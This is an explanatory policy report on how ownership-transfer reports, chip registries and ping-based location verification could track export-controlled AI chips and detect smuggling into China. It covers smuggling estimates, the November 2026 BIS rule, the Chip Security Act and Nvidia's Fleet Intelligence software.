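# Ownership-transfer reports and on-chip location verification for tracking AI chips

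## The tracking problem and the two proposed records

Under its export controls, the United States restricts the sale of its best AI chips to China, but it has trouble finding out where chips go once they leave the country. Ownership-transfer reports and on-chip location verification are two proposed ways to track chips after their sale. A transfer report is a filing that tells an authority which chips have passed from one owner to another. In location verification, the chip sends a signed reply to a trusted computer, and the time the reply takes limits how far away the chip can be.

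An AI chip, or AI accelerator, is a data-centre processor built for AI work, such as the H100 from Nvidia, the leading company in the field. Training a leading AI model takes thousands of these chips running together, so a country that controls their supply has some control over who can build such models. The US Commerce Department first restricted advanced chips as a class in October 2022 and tightened the rules a year later. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the aim is to limit Chinese companies' access to the computing power that frontier models need, for both military and civilian purposes. The government has since both loosened and tightened the restrictions. In December 2025, the Trump administration agreed to let Nvidia sell the H200, an older model, to approved Chinese customers (Lau, Frame and colleagues,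 *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026).

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers and enforces the controls, but it is small for the job. In *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), the think tank CNAS put BIS's whole budget at $191 million and calculated that the smugglers in just three reported cases had probably made more than twice what BIS spends on export enforcement in a year.

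American export law covers re-exports, from one foreign country to another, and in-country transfers, where a chip changes hands inside a foreign country, but BIS often doesn't know about these later transactions. Until November 2026, as the law firm A&O Shearman explains in *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026), the controls generally applied to shipments to China and Macau and to buyers with a headquarters or parent company there. A Malaysian company with a Malaysian parent could generally buy H100s without a licence, and no rule required it to tell the US government when it resold them.

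Smugglers use that gap. Erich Grunewald, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, described the usual route in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*: a shell company or distributor in a third country such as Malaysia imports the chips legally, somebody relabels them and ships them to China, and the shell company disappears. Export lawyers call this diversion, which means moving a controlled chip to a place or user that its export authorization does not allow. An investigator working from the original export papers may find that the last company named in them no longer exists.

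Even a big and visible buyer can be hard to audit. Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors by late 2025, according to press reports that the research organisation Epoch AI cites in *Diversion and resale* (2026). Nvidia counted about 86,000 across Megaspeed's sites. Nobody has publicly accounted for the other 50,000, and under Epoch's model it is possible that none of them went to China. Megaspeed says it complies with export law. Commerce put it on the Entity List, its blacklist of foreign companies, in November 2026.

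### How many chips reach China

The most recent estimate, from Epoch AI, is that smugglers had brought chips with the computing power of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. That median would be about a third of all the AI computing power in China. A tracking system would have to follow physical chips, and Epoch's median for those is lower, about 466,000, because a newer chip counts for more than one H100.

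Epoch's published figure combines two estimates, one based on supply and one on sales, because every smuggled chip has to leave the legitimate supply chain and then find a buyer in China. For the first, Epoch added up the diversions alleged in indictments and press investigations. These came to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, half of them from the indictment of several Super Micro employees. Epoch lowered this total to account for allegations that might be false and chips that might never have arrived, then raised it to account for undetected smuggling, which gave a median of about 530,000. For the second, Epoch multiplied the number of vendors in China's grey market (between 38 and 150 in 2024) by the number of chips each might sell in a year (from about 200 to 12,000). Adding an allowance for chips that never pass through a vendor gave about 700,000.

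The weak point in the estimate is the share of smuggling that gets detected, which nobody has measured for chips. Epoch's central guess is 25%, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. Epoch acknowledges that rates of 10% and 80% would imply very different totals.

CNAS had earlier estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a median of around 140,000. It simulated two smuggling routes. In one, shell companies buy modest numbers of chips from resellers in third countries and re-export them. In the other, smugglers set up working cloud companies as fronts, buy large volumes directly from server builders or chip makers, and send a portion on to China. Where possible, CNAS took inputs such as the number of fronts and the size of orders from known cases. Epoch's later estimate for 2024 is close, at 169,000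 chips, but the agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because Epoch borrowed much of its model of the Chinese market from CNAS.

So the upper end of the best public estimate is more than five times the lower end. A government with a reliable list of chips, their owners and their locations could replace much of that guesswork with counting.

### One server, two records

Suppose an American manufacturer sells a server with eight H100s to a cloud company in Kuala Lumpur. A year later, the cloud company sells it to a second firm, which gives an address in the Malaysian state of Johor.

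Under a system of transfer reports, the seller files a notice with the serial numbers of the eight chips, the old owner, the new owner, the date and the new address. The authority updates its chip registry, a database that lists each chip with its current owner and its declared site, the address where the owner says it is installed. BIS now knows that a firm it may never have heard of holds eight H100s, though it still has only the firm's word for where the server is. It can look into the firm's ownership or send an inspector to Johor.

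In delay-based location verification, often called ping-based, a landmark server (a trusted computer at a known place, say in Singapore) sends each chip a challenge. The chip signs its reply with a secret key stored inside it, and the landmark server measures the round-trip time. No signal travels faster than light, so a quick enough reply proves that the chip is within a certain distance of the landmark. If the Johor firm has shipped the server containing the chips to Shenzhen, they can't reply quickly enough. But the reply carries no information about ownership. If the firm is a front for a Chinese company and keeps that server in Johor, the chips will pass every check.

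CNAS included both measures among its six recommendations. It proposed that BIS use its existing powers to require notification of exports, re-exports and ownership transfers of controlled AI chips. It also proposed that chip designers add software with which an owner can prove that a chip is not in China, and that BIS make periodic proof a condition of importing chips. CNAS expected location checks to expose both the smuggled devices and the exporters and later buyers responsible for them. Identifying those exporters and buyers also requires a record of who bought each chip, which a location check does not provide.

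That record might be an ordinary sales ledger at Nvidia or a server maker, which would identify the first buyer but perhaps not the third. Honest firms will file transfer reports, at some cost, but smugglers can lie or not file at all. On-chip location verification depends less on the owner's honesty, so people disagree about whether the reports would still add anything once chips can verify their location.

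### The law in December 2026

American law has no general duty to report the resale of an AI chip, but it now has a narrow one. On 19 November 2026, a Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule took effect that requires a licence to export, re-export or transfer advanced chips to or within Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. The bureau's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) justifies the choice of countries by their higher-than-normal risk of diversion. *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), by the law firm Holland & Knight, adds that the United Arab Emirates has a similar requirement with different exceptions.

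The owner of the server in Kuala Lumpur now needs a licence from BIS before selling it to the firm in Johor, so BIS should learn the buyer's name in advance, provided the owner applies. No licence is needed if the end user has an American parent company and somebody files a monthly report. *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (National Law Review, 2026) lists the report's contents: the parties and their ultimate parents, the final destination and any further end users, the product's name and stock-keeping number, its export classification and processing performance, the quantity and the date. This is close to a transfer report, but it has no serial numbers, and a stock-keeping number identifies a model of chip, not an individual one. BIS could learn that eight H100s had moved without learning which eight. The report also covers only buyers with American parents, who are presumably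 not the ones BIS worries about most.

Part of the same rule applies worldwide. It requires a licence when a seller knows that chips are going to a data centre that provides large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries. It also applies if a data centre takes on such customers later. Sellers must warn their buyers of this. The warning is passed down the chain of sale, but BIS does not routinely receive a copy.

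Congress has been working on a broader measure, the Chip Security Act, which members of both parties introduced in May 2025. An August 2025 version would have obliged Commerce to require location verification on exported chips and notifications from licence holders (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025). The Act's Republican sponsor, Bill Huizenga (2026), offered a June 2026 version as an amendment to the House defence bill. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* is more flexible on both requirements.

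The Act would still oblige Commerce, within a year of enactment, to require a "chip security mechanism" on every covered chip that a company exports, re-exports or transfers within a foreign country. The mechanism must make it possible to check reliably whether anyone has illegally moved the chip to a country of concern, such as China. Acceptable methods include ping-based location verification through a landmark server, periodic on-site audits or inventories, and periodic attestations from an American company, or another that Commerce trusts, that it still controls all its chips. Commerce may accept other methods too. A chip could therefore comply without ever answering a ping. Infobae reports in *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026) that MIT Technology Review judged pings the hardest option to evade, and that the Center for Security and Emerging Technology,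 a research centre, found them the cheapest.

Notice to Commerce has become optional. Under Huizenga's text, the final rule "may include a reporting requirement" for cases where a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip has not gone to a forbidden destination, including cases with evidence of tampering. The owner would have reasonable time to check or repair the mechanism before having to report. Even if Commerce adopts this requirement, it would not cover ordinary resales.

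The part of the text most relevant to transfer reports is a short list of enforcement powers. Commerce may verify the ownership and location of exported chips. It may "maintain a record of covered integrated circuit products", with the location and current end user of each. It may also require anyone involved in making, selling, distributing or guarding the chips to supply the information for that record. These powers are enough to build a chip registry and make owners report to it, but they are optional, so Commerce could rely on pings and audits instead.

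The text does not direct Commerce to require a kill switch, a geofence or any physical change to the hardware for location verification, and it does not apply to chips inside the United States. If Commerce learned that a chip had been diverted, it would then have to pursue the people responsible.

The bill is not yet law. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it by 42 votes to 0 on 26 March 2026 (FastDemocracy, *Chip Security Act*, 2025). By November it was in the Senate's version of the annual defence bill, as The Korea Times reported in *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). The last lawmaker whose consent was needed, Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott, agreed on 3 December to include it in the final package. *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, by Maggie Eastland, cites people familiar with the talks who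 said the bill had changed very little. Negotiators had not yet released the final wording, which may differ from Huizenga's, and both chambers still had to pass the package. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, so passage looks likely. If the one-year deadline survives, chips would have to carry a security mechanism from around the end of 2027.

Nvidia has moved sooner. In March 2026 its industry association called the bill's requirements unproven and possibly unworkable. But on 30 November, with its chief executive about to testify in Congress, Nvidia said it would require some overseas cloud providers to run Fleet Intelligence, its software for verifying which chips a customer has and where they are, so that the Commerce Department can audit them. Nvidia says the software now covers more than 100,000 data-centre processors (CBS News, *Nvidia expands chip export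 controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*).

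## What a transfer report records and where it goes wrong

BIS has no standard form for a full transfer report, but the proposals suggest that one would list the chips' serial numbers, the two owners, the date, the declared site and the buyer's intended use.

The most important entries in a transfer report are the chips' identifiers. Manufacturers already give each chip a serial number, and the report has to list every one, because someone could swap the chips without changing the number of servers. Tom's Hardware, a technology news site, has described companies that took the accelerators out of servers after an inspection. A report that listed only the servers would still look correct. Anyone can print a serial number on a label, so a stronger system would use the secret key inside the chip.

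The chain begins when the manufacturer enrols a new chip in the registry. After that, both sides of each sale have to take part. If only the seller filed, it could claim to have sold chips that it had kept or sent elsewhere, so the authority shouldn't change the registered owner until the buyer confirms. The buyer can also offer better proof, because it can install the chip and have it sign a message, while the seller has no good way to prove that it no longer has the chip. A reseller that keeps the chips in their boxes can't have them sign messages, so it would have to sign a form instead.

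When a report comes in, the authority can check from its office whether the identifiers exist, whether the seller is the registered owner, whether the buyer or its parent is on the Entity List, and whether the address belongs to a building that could house the chips. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, a report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), also suggest comparing the declared use with the buyer's line of business. That might have helped in the case of two men who, prosecutors allege, used a fake property company in Tampa, Florida, as a front to send 400 Nvidia A100s to China (Fortune, 2026).

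### A chain with a missing link

There are two reports on the server from Kuala Lumpur, one from when the manufacturer sold it to the cloud company and another from when the cloud company sold it to the Johor firm. The cloud company is the buyer in the first report and the seller in the second, which links the reports into a chain of custody. Suppose a third report then shows a reseller in Penang selling the same eight chips to a data centre in Bangkok.

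| Sale | Seller | Buyer | Registered owner before the sale | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Manufacturer | Cloud company, Kuala Lumpur | Manufacturer | Matches |
| 2 | Cloud company, Kuala Lumpur | Firm in Johor | Cloud company, Kuala Lumpur | Matches |
| 3 | Reseller, Penang | Data centre, Bangkok | Firm in Johor | Does not match |

The Penang reseller never appears as a buyer in the reports, but BIS knows which firms to ask about the gap. The Johor firm may have sold it the server without either of them filing a report. Somebody may also have mistyped the serial numbers, or the reseller may be selling chips it doesn't have.

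If the Johor firm replies that the server is still in its racks, two companies claim the same eight chips, and at least one is wrong. The duplicate could be a clerical error, or someone may have put a real chip's number on something else. Avellar and Grunewald note that in the Super Micro case, the defendants allegedly set up non-working replicas of servers that had already gone to China, with manufacturer labels and serial-number stickers. If one of the real servers had later come up for sale through a company that filed reports, the registry would have had two claimants for it.

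But if the Johor firm sends the server to Shenzhen and files nothing, the registry still lists the Johor firm as the owner, just as it would if the server had never moved, and no later report contradicts it. Comparing successive reports catches chips that leave the reported market and come back, but most smuggled chips presumably never do.

One remedy is to pick chips from the registry at random and ask to see them. Avellar and Grunewald propose giving the owner 24 to 48 hours to ship a particular chip to a nearby US embassy, consulate or commercial office. A chip smuggled to Shenzhen would probably arrive late or not at all. Data centres already have to pull some chips out of working servers. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 A100s and H100s at an American supercomputing centre, which replaced about 0.45% of them a year. The embassies would need secure storage and staff who can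 recognise a swapped label, and BIS would need a registry to know who has each chip.

### Shipments on file, holdings unknown

Exporters already report a good deal to the US government. Before a shipment leaves, the exporter or its freight forwarder must file Electronic Export Information, which details the shipment, through a government system that issues a transaction number as proof. BIS, the Census Bureau and customs officers can see these filings, but the public can't. Licence applications add the quantity and the intended end user. IAPS's *New BIS Licensing Policy for H200s* describes further documents for H200s going to China, including lists of remote users in countries of concern and plans for checking customers and guarding the chips.

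Nearly all of this describes shipments. Avellar and Grunewald point out that the filings show the total a company has received, which may be quite different from what it has now. A company that imported 1,000 chips and sold 400 looks the same in the export filings as one that kept them all. The general record-keeping rule doesn't help much, because it doesn't cover inventory logs.

The closest BIS had to a regular stocktake was its Data Center Validated End User programme. Companies approved in advance could receive chips without a licence for each shipment, but had to keep inventory logs and report to BIS twice a year. The November 2026 rule abolished the programme, although, as the National Law Review notes, the general Validated End User programme is still available. BIS gained its closest equivalent to a transfer report in the same month.

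The new monthly reports cover buyers in the five diversion-risk countries whose parent companies are American, and are due on the first business day of the following month. They too list transactions. Under the rule, exporters are also expected to keep records of how a foreign data centre checks its own customers, including whether Chinese companies own or control any of them. Exporters submit those records only if BIS asks for them.

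Malaysia may end up with better information on chip holdings than the United States has. Its trade minister said in November 2026 that data centres there would have to disclose their GPU imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Power use provides a crude check on a declared inventory, since a data centre that reports 10,000 busy accelerators should be using a lot of electricity.

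### Proposals for a registry

*Evaluating an AI Chip Registration Policy* (Cheng, 2024) examines what a registry would require under American law. Convergence Analysis, the research group Cheng was writing for, proposed legislation that would direct BIS to set up registration and transfer reporting for high-end chips and give it more money to do so. Registration at the factory looked easy, since Nvidia and AMD had more than 95% of the market and BIS would have to deal with only two or three companies.

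Transfers looked much harder. The International Traffic in Arms Regulations were a precedent for making American organisations report when they pass on military goods, but Convergence found no precedent for making two foreign companies report a sale between themselves. It proposed expanding the foreign direct product rule, under which the United States claims control over some foreign-made goods that depend on American technology. A company that refused to report could lose access to future chips. Convergence predicted that allies would object to this as American overreach.

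The November 2026 rule has since come close to setting the missing precedent. Whoever exports, re-exports or transfers the chips must file its monthly reports, as Morrison Foerster explains, so a Malaysian seller may have to file one for a sale inside Malaysia. Convergence was also too pessimistic about on-chip security features, which it considered difficult to build and probably easy to bypass. Nvidia's tracking software has resolved the concern about building them, but not yet the concern about bypassing them.

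Yonadav Shavit proposed a chip-owner directory in 2023 for another purpose, checking that companies follow rules on large training runs. An inspector checking those rules has to know who owns enough chips for such a run.

A registry for export controls has a narrower job, but it still has to track chips through a large and complicated market. Some customers buy directly from Nvidia, some from server builders such as Dell or Lenovo, and others through distributors. There are only a few major distributors, but they sell through many small resellers around the world. Avellar and Grunewald conclude that tracing the paperwork for every chip after the fact isn't feasible, so they would have auditors trace a random sample. A registry avoids some of that work by recording each sale when it happens. Avellar and Grunewald support a registry, partly because it would put conflicting reports side by side,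 but they doubt that every foreign government and re-exporter would cooperate.

Harithas's *Mapping the Chip Smuggling Pipeline and Improving Export Control Compliance* proposes that BIS rely more on the companies that carry the chips. The US government would approve logistics providers in advance and assign one to each shipment at the point of sale. Digital waybills would make the shipping papers harder to forge, and the carrier would have to tell BIS when a consignment failed to arrive on time. This would give BIS a warning that doesn't depend on the buyer's honesty. However, the carrier's monitoring ends at delivery, so the Johor firm could receive its server on schedule and ship it to Shenzhen a month later.

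### What trade records have caught

Investigators have detected chip diversion even from ordinary trade records. C4ADS (2026), an American nonprofit that monitors illicit trade, combined Southeast Asian trade data with Chinese government records and company records. It identified 50 export shipments of restricted Nvidia chips, worth about $13.4 million in total, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025.

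Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold* reports that some chips travelled from Taiwan to Vietnam, which has chip-testing plants that could innocently explain the trip, and then on to Hong Kong. Two companies dominated the Hong Kong trade. One of them traded $8.7 million of chips on a single day in March 2025, shortly before the United States tightened its controls. Some of the high-value entries lacked figures for weight, freight or insurance and gave suspiciously round import values.

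In earlier work by C4ADS with the New York Times, trade records indicated that a Vietnamese company was importing servers with restricted Nvidia chips from Taiwan and had also shipped out similar servers. Investigators can use such records to show that a company received and shipped the same kind of server, but they need serial numbers to show that they were the same machines. All Eyes on Wagner (2025), a group that investigates using public data, similarly used export records to find six shipments of A100s and H100s, worth $642,060, for two Chinese companies.

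These are small numbers. The Wire China described a 2024 sale of 60 H100 baseboards, each of which connects up to eight chips, for $10.8 million. That is at least $22,500 a chip, and at that price $13.4 million buys at most about 600. The true count may be higher because some of the traced shipments contained cheaper models, but Epoch AI's median estimate for all smuggling through 2025 is the equivalent of 660,000 H100s. C4ADS considers its figures almost certainly too low because it counted only chips that the documents mentioned explicitly. The figures therefore omit servers that smugglers described as something else on customs forms.

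C4ADS has also worked backwards from the buyers in *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* (2026), which covers Chinese contracts from July 2025 to mid-January 2026. In those contracts, universities and research institutions bought at least 56 restricted American-designed chips for $1.7 million. The chips were often a few lines in a large order for many products, and the sellers were often regional resellers with no established licence to sell Nvidia's products. One state institute awarded a contract for four A100s to a supplier that was not an authorised Nvidia distributor. If BIS could get the serial numbers of those four chips and look them up in a registry, it would have the name of the last owner to file a report, which would be a much better place to start than the original export papers.

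### How smugglers get round the reports

The simplest way to beat a transfer report is to file a false one. Hao Global, which bought those 60 baseboards, told Lenovo's compliance team that they were for an end user in the United States. The real buyer was in Shenzhen. In November 2024 a courier collected the boards from Lenovo's distribution centre in North Carolina, took them to New York and flew them to Singapore and then Hong Kong. A registry would have recorded an ordinary domestic sale, confirmed by both sides. Requiring confirmation stops a seller from inventing a sale, but it doesn't detect a buyer who plans to smuggle the goods.

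BISI's *AI Chip Smuggling* describes a March 2026 case in which three people allegedly signed false certifications for an order of 750 servers worth about $170 million. Prosecutors can use the signature on a false filing, but a smuggler who sells chips and files nothing leaves only an out-of-date entry in the registry.

A front company can also answer every question on the form truthfully. The Economist's *How China is still getting its hands on Nvidia's gear* cites a lawyer in the region who says that Chinese companies can get restricted chips fairly easily by setting up local subsidiaries. WireScreen, which sells corporate-ownership data and so has an interest in the matter, says the controls have led to more shell companies and rebranding. The authority can require buyers to declare their ultimate owners, but it would then have to verify those declarations too.

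When a shell company dissolves, its chips stay registered in its name. BIS could compare the registry with national company registers and treat any chip with a defunct owner as missing. This would be cheap and probably worth doing, but BIS would discover the loss some time after the chips had gone, when nobody was left at the company to question.

BIS would also have trouble questioning foreign resellers. American export law applies to them, and BIS can fine them without going through a foreign court, but Avellar and Grunewald think that seeing their stock records or inspecting their warehouses may be impractical without formal agreements with the resellers' governments. They would therefore use document checks mainly to confirm that American companies and their overseas subsidiaries aren't selling directly to forbidden customers. Most of the known schemes involve somebody further down the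 chain, and C4ADS wants stronger and more consistent checks on those intermediaries.

A refundable deposit might influence resellers that inspectors can't reach. The manufacturer could pay, say, 5% of a chip's price at enrolment, and the authority could return it to the registered owner in five yearly instalments. On a $22,500 chip that is $225 a year, which is too little to deter a smuggler but would give an honest owner a reason to keep its entry up to date. BIS could also ask about chips whose instalments went unclaimed. However, a front company that still existed could keep collecting instalments for chips that were in Shenzhen.

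## How a chip can prove roughly where it is

Using a landmark server in Singapore, the Johor firm could show in a fraction of a second, without a site visit, that its eight H100s aren't in Shenzhen. The same check couldn't confirm that they are at the address the firm gave.

### One challenge and one reply

O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, describe how the exchange would work. The chip and the landmark first set up an encrypted connection over the internet. Then:

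1. The landmark picks a long random number, sends it to the chip as a challenge and starts timing.
2. The chip signs the number with its secret key and sends the signature back.
3. The landmark stops timing when the reply arrives. It checks the signature with the chip's public key, which can confirm the chip's signatures but can't produce them.
4. If the signature is good, the landmark converts the round-trip time into a maximum distance.

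The challenge has to be new each time. If owners could predict it, they could have the chip sign replies in advance and leave them on a computer next to the landmark. The signature ties the reply to one chip, as long as nobody has copied that chip's key. The chip doesn't need a trustworthy clock because the landmark can do all the timing, as IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* points out.

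### From a delay to a distance

Let *T* be the round-trip time, *d* the straight-line distance between the landmark and the chip, and *v* the fastest speed at which a signal could travel. The signal has to cover the distance twice, so *T* is at least 2*d*/*v*. Rearranging gives the bound:

*d* ≤ *v* × *T* / 2

On a real network, cables bend, routers hold messages in queues and the chip takes time to sign. All of this makes *T* longer, which loosens the bound but never makes it false. The landmark can compute the bound without measuring each source of delay separately.

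Light travels at about 300,000 km per second in a vacuum and about 200,000 km per second in fibre-optic cable. Each millisecond of round-trip time therefore adds 150 km to the chip's maximum possible distance from the landmark at the vacuum speed, or 100 km at the fibre speed. If the chip takes 5 milliseconds to sign, the landmark has to treat that time as possible travel time, which adds 750 km to the bound at the vacuum speed, so designers have a good reason to keep the timed step short.

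A cautious verifier should assume that signals travel at the full speed of light, because the owner may have radio or laser links, which are faster than fibre. But this assumption makes more honest chips fail the test when their network connections are indirect, so IAPS uses the fibre speed in its own examples and keeps the higher speed in reserve. After some experiments with real ping times, IAPS thought that honest chips might fail in more than half of cases at the higher speed.

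One of IAPS's examples shows how much the assumed signal speed matters. A chip in Tokyo answers a landmark in Osaka with a one-way time of 4.665 milliseconds, so at fibre speed it is within 933 km of Osaka. IAPS concludes that the chip is very unlikely to be in China. But at the full speed of light, the chip could be up to about 1,400 km away, a range that includes Shanghai, about 1,360 km from Osaka. (That last distance and the ones below are straight lines over the globe, calculated from map coordinates.) A landmark in Tokyo would solve the problem, but IAPS left it out for the sake of the exercise.

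### Singapore and Hanoi

Singapore is a good place for a landmark. Apart from China's small outposts in the South China Sea, the nearest Chinese territory is the southern tip of Hainan island, about 1,970 km away. Light takes 13.1 milliseconds to get there and back, so a chip that replies within 13 milliseconds can't be in Hainan or in Shenzhen, which is about 2,600 km away.

A data centre in Johor might be 50 km from the landmark. The round trip takes half a millisecond in fibre, which leaves more than 12 milliseconds for detours, congestion and signing. The Johor firm should be able to pass this test even with a mediocre connection, and even if the verifier assumes that signals travel at the full speed of light.

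Ruling out China is much harder for a chip in Hanoi, because the Chinese border is only about 140 km away. A landmark in the city would need to receive a reply within 0.93 milliseconds. If the data centre is 30 km from the landmark, the round trip through the fibre takes 0.3 milliseconds, which leaves about 0.6 milliseconds for everything else. The Singapore landmark can't rule out China either, because Hanoi is farther from Singapore than Hainan is. Even over a perfect link, any reply from Hanoi would be slow enough to have come from Hainan.

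| Landmark | Chip | Landmark to chip | Landmark to China | Fastest reply over fibre | Slowest reply that rules out China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Johor | 50 km | 1,970 km | 0.5 ms | 13.1 ms |
| Singapore | Hanoi | 2,200 km | 1,970 km | 22 ms | 13.1 ms |
| Hanoi | 30 km from the landmark | 30 km | 140 km | 0.3 ms | 0.93 ms |

Replies can arrive in under a millisecond over the public internet. Alpay and Alpay (2026) measured a 0.79-millisecond reply from a machine with a rented Nvidia B200 chip in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*. But the machine was answering an ordinary network probe, and the chip didn't have to sign anything. If the delay were the same near Hanoi, the chip would have about 0.14 milliseconds left to sign its reply. Putting a landmark inside the data centre would remove most of the travel time, but the owner could get access to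 it.

### A slow reply proves very little

Owners can delay a reply, but they can't make it travel faster than light. Alpay and Alpay therefore call round-trip time one-sided evidence. A reply in 2 milliseconds proves that the chip is within 300 km of the landmark. A reply in 200 milliseconds doesn't narrow down the location at all, because light could travel 30,000 km each way in that time and no two places on Earth are more than about 20,000 km apart.

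Honest owners' chips can also be slow to reply, because internet traffic often takes roundabout routes. IAPS gives an average round trip of about 356 milliseconds between Seoul and Shanghai. Bratislava is about nine times as far from Seoul, but the average round trip there is slightly shorter. So a verifier can't take a long delay as a sign that a chip is far away, let alone that it is in China.

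In IAPS's other example, a Japanese company has resold a chip to a buyer in Shanghai. A signal between the chip and the Osaka landmark takes 24.24 milliseconds one way, so at fibre speed the chip could be up to 4,848 km from Osaka. Both Shanghai and Tokyo are within that distance, so the measurement can't show whether the chip has left Japan. IAPS concludes only that China can't be ruled out and that somebody should investigate.

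O'Gara and colleagues suggest that when replies are too slow to rule out a forbidden country, regulators should treat the chip as if it might be there. Under this rule, an owner gains nothing by adding delay. To be fair to owners with poor connections, the landmark can send many challenges and keep only the fastest reply, because congestion can only slow replies down.

Adding delay does help an owner deceive systems that use delay to estimate distance, rather than only to set an upper limit on it. IAPS cites 2010 work in which Gill and colleagues used extra delay to move a computer's apparent position by up to 1,000 km, with a 74% chance of escaping detection. This is a good reason for export controls to rely on the simple upper limit, even though more elaborate methods locate a chip more precisely when its owner is honest.

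### Not in China, or at this address

To detect smuggling, a verifier mostly needs to know whether a chip is outside China. IAPS considers this much easier than locating a chip anywhere in the world, and thinks it is worth solving as soon as possible. A single fast reply from the chip to a well-placed landmark is enough to show that it is outside China.

The check is less useful for confirming that a chip is at its declared site. If one of the Johor chips responds to the Singapore landmark in 1 millisecond, it is within 150 km of it. That area includes all of Singapore, much of Johor and the Indonesian island of Batam. The firm could move the server to another data centre in Johor, or to Singapore, and the chips would still pass. Since November 2026, a move to Singapore may need a licence from BIS, but this check wouldn't reveal the move.

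More landmarks would narrow the area, because the chip has to lie within every landmark's circle. IAPS cites algorithms with a median error below 10 km where landmarks are plentiful, but notes that most academic work on locating devices doesn't account for owners who try to mislead the system. To confirm a site to within a few kilometres, a verifier would need several landmarks in each city of interest, and even then it couldn't tell which of two neighbouring buildings held the server.

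The imprecision does have an advantage for owners, who may not want a foreign government to know the precise location of their equipment. In AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025), Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, says that the check would reveal neither a chip's exact location nor anything about what a customer is doing with it.

### Why not GPS

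GPS can be accurate to a few metres, but its signals are weak and often don't get through the walls of a data centre. A chip would also need an antenna, and there is little room to add hardware to the chip itself.

Security is the bigger problem. A GPS receiver works out its position from the signals around it, and the owner controls those signals. IAPS cites one demonstration of fake GPS signals that cost about $200, and another in which researchers at the University of Texas steered an $80 million yacht off course without its instruments detecting anything. If the signals are fake, the chip's GPS position will be false even if the chip signs it with a valid key. IAPS has similar doubts about internet addresses, Wi-Fi networks and mobile-phone masts, which an owner can also manipulate.

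Satellites might still be useful in places like Hanoi. For sites close to a restricted country, O'Gara and colleagues suggest newer services that authenticate their signals, such as one from Europe's Galileo system. The data centre would probably have to install antennas, and it might need a secure clock near the chips to prevent anyone from recording a genuine signal and replaying it later.

### What developers have built

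Developers have already tried the timing check on the H100, in what Avellar and Grunewald describe as a rudimentary but successful prototype. Transformer reports that its landmarks were ordinary servers rented from Google Cloud Run. Neither source gives the prototype's accuracy, but it suggests that the check needs no new hardware. This matters because major changes to a chip's design usually take two to three years, according to Transformer. James Petrie, a chip-security specialist at the Future of Life Institute, told AI Frontiers that Nvidia could add the feature with a firmware update, because the secret key is already on the chip.

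The best public figures on accuracy come from Alpay and Alpay, who located rented chips by timing the network path to the machines that housed them. They used the speed of signals in fibre and public landmarks, most of them volunteer-run probes in the RIPE Atlas network. With 168 usable landmarks, they placed the B200 within 44 km of the data centre its provider declared. They placed an older V100 within 270 km of its declared site, using 167 landmarks, the nearest of which was farther away than in the B200 test.

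An earlier test on a machine in Bulgaria used only 30 landmarks, and the smallest circle had a radius of 3,168 km. The timing data were consistent with the true location and ruled out nine of ten false ones, but they did not rule out the tenth, Reykjavik. The false locations were scattered around the world, so the test was far easier than telling Hanoi from the Chinese side of the border.

The B200 test also included a bad landmark. One probe measured a delay of less than a millisecond, although its registered position was too far away for a signal to make the trip in that time. Alpay and Alpay attributed this to a wrong entry in the probe's records and discarded its measurement. The other 168 probes made the error easy to spot, but a network with only one landmark near each data centre wouldn't have had that protection.

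None of these measurements involved a signature from the chip. Alpay and Alpay identified the chips by small timing differences in their memory, so their figures show how well the network side of the method can work, not how a complete system would perform.

### Nvidia's software

In December 2025, Nvidia announced software that would collect readings from a customer's chips and display them on a dashboard. Nvidia described the software as opt-in and customer-installed, and said that it couldn't change anything on the chips and that the chips contained no tracking hardware or kill switches. Avellar and Grunewald say that the software's location feature estimates a chip's position from communication delays with servers run by Nvidia, and that it would reportedly appear first on Blackwell, the generation after the H100. Tom's Hardware, citing a Reuters report, said Nvidia had so far demonstrated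 the feature only in private.

The software is now generally available for free under the name Fleet Intelligence. Converge Digest reported the launch in May 2026. According to Nvidia's launch post, it supports the Hopper (which includes the H100), Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations of data-centre chips. Later Nvidia release notes add older models such as the A100 and L40.

Fleet Intelligence offers attestation only on Blackwell and newer chips, according to Nvidia's *RPM Installation* guide. The chip signs measurements of its firmware and settings, and an Nvidia service compares them with the expected values daily or on demand. A pass shows that the chip is genuine and that nobody has altered its configuration. The Johor firm could add its eight H100s to the dashboard but couldn't use attestation on them, though the prototype suggests that the H100 itself isn't the obstacle.

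Even a successful attestation doesn't establish where a chip is. In Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide (v1.1)*, customers create "compute zones", which can be data centres, states or countries, and assign their machines to them. A machine in Shenzhen could therefore appear in a zone called Johor. Neither the guide nor the launch post describes a timing check. Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence* release notes for version 1.9 mention a "location" field, but it isn't clear from the name how Nvidia fills it in.

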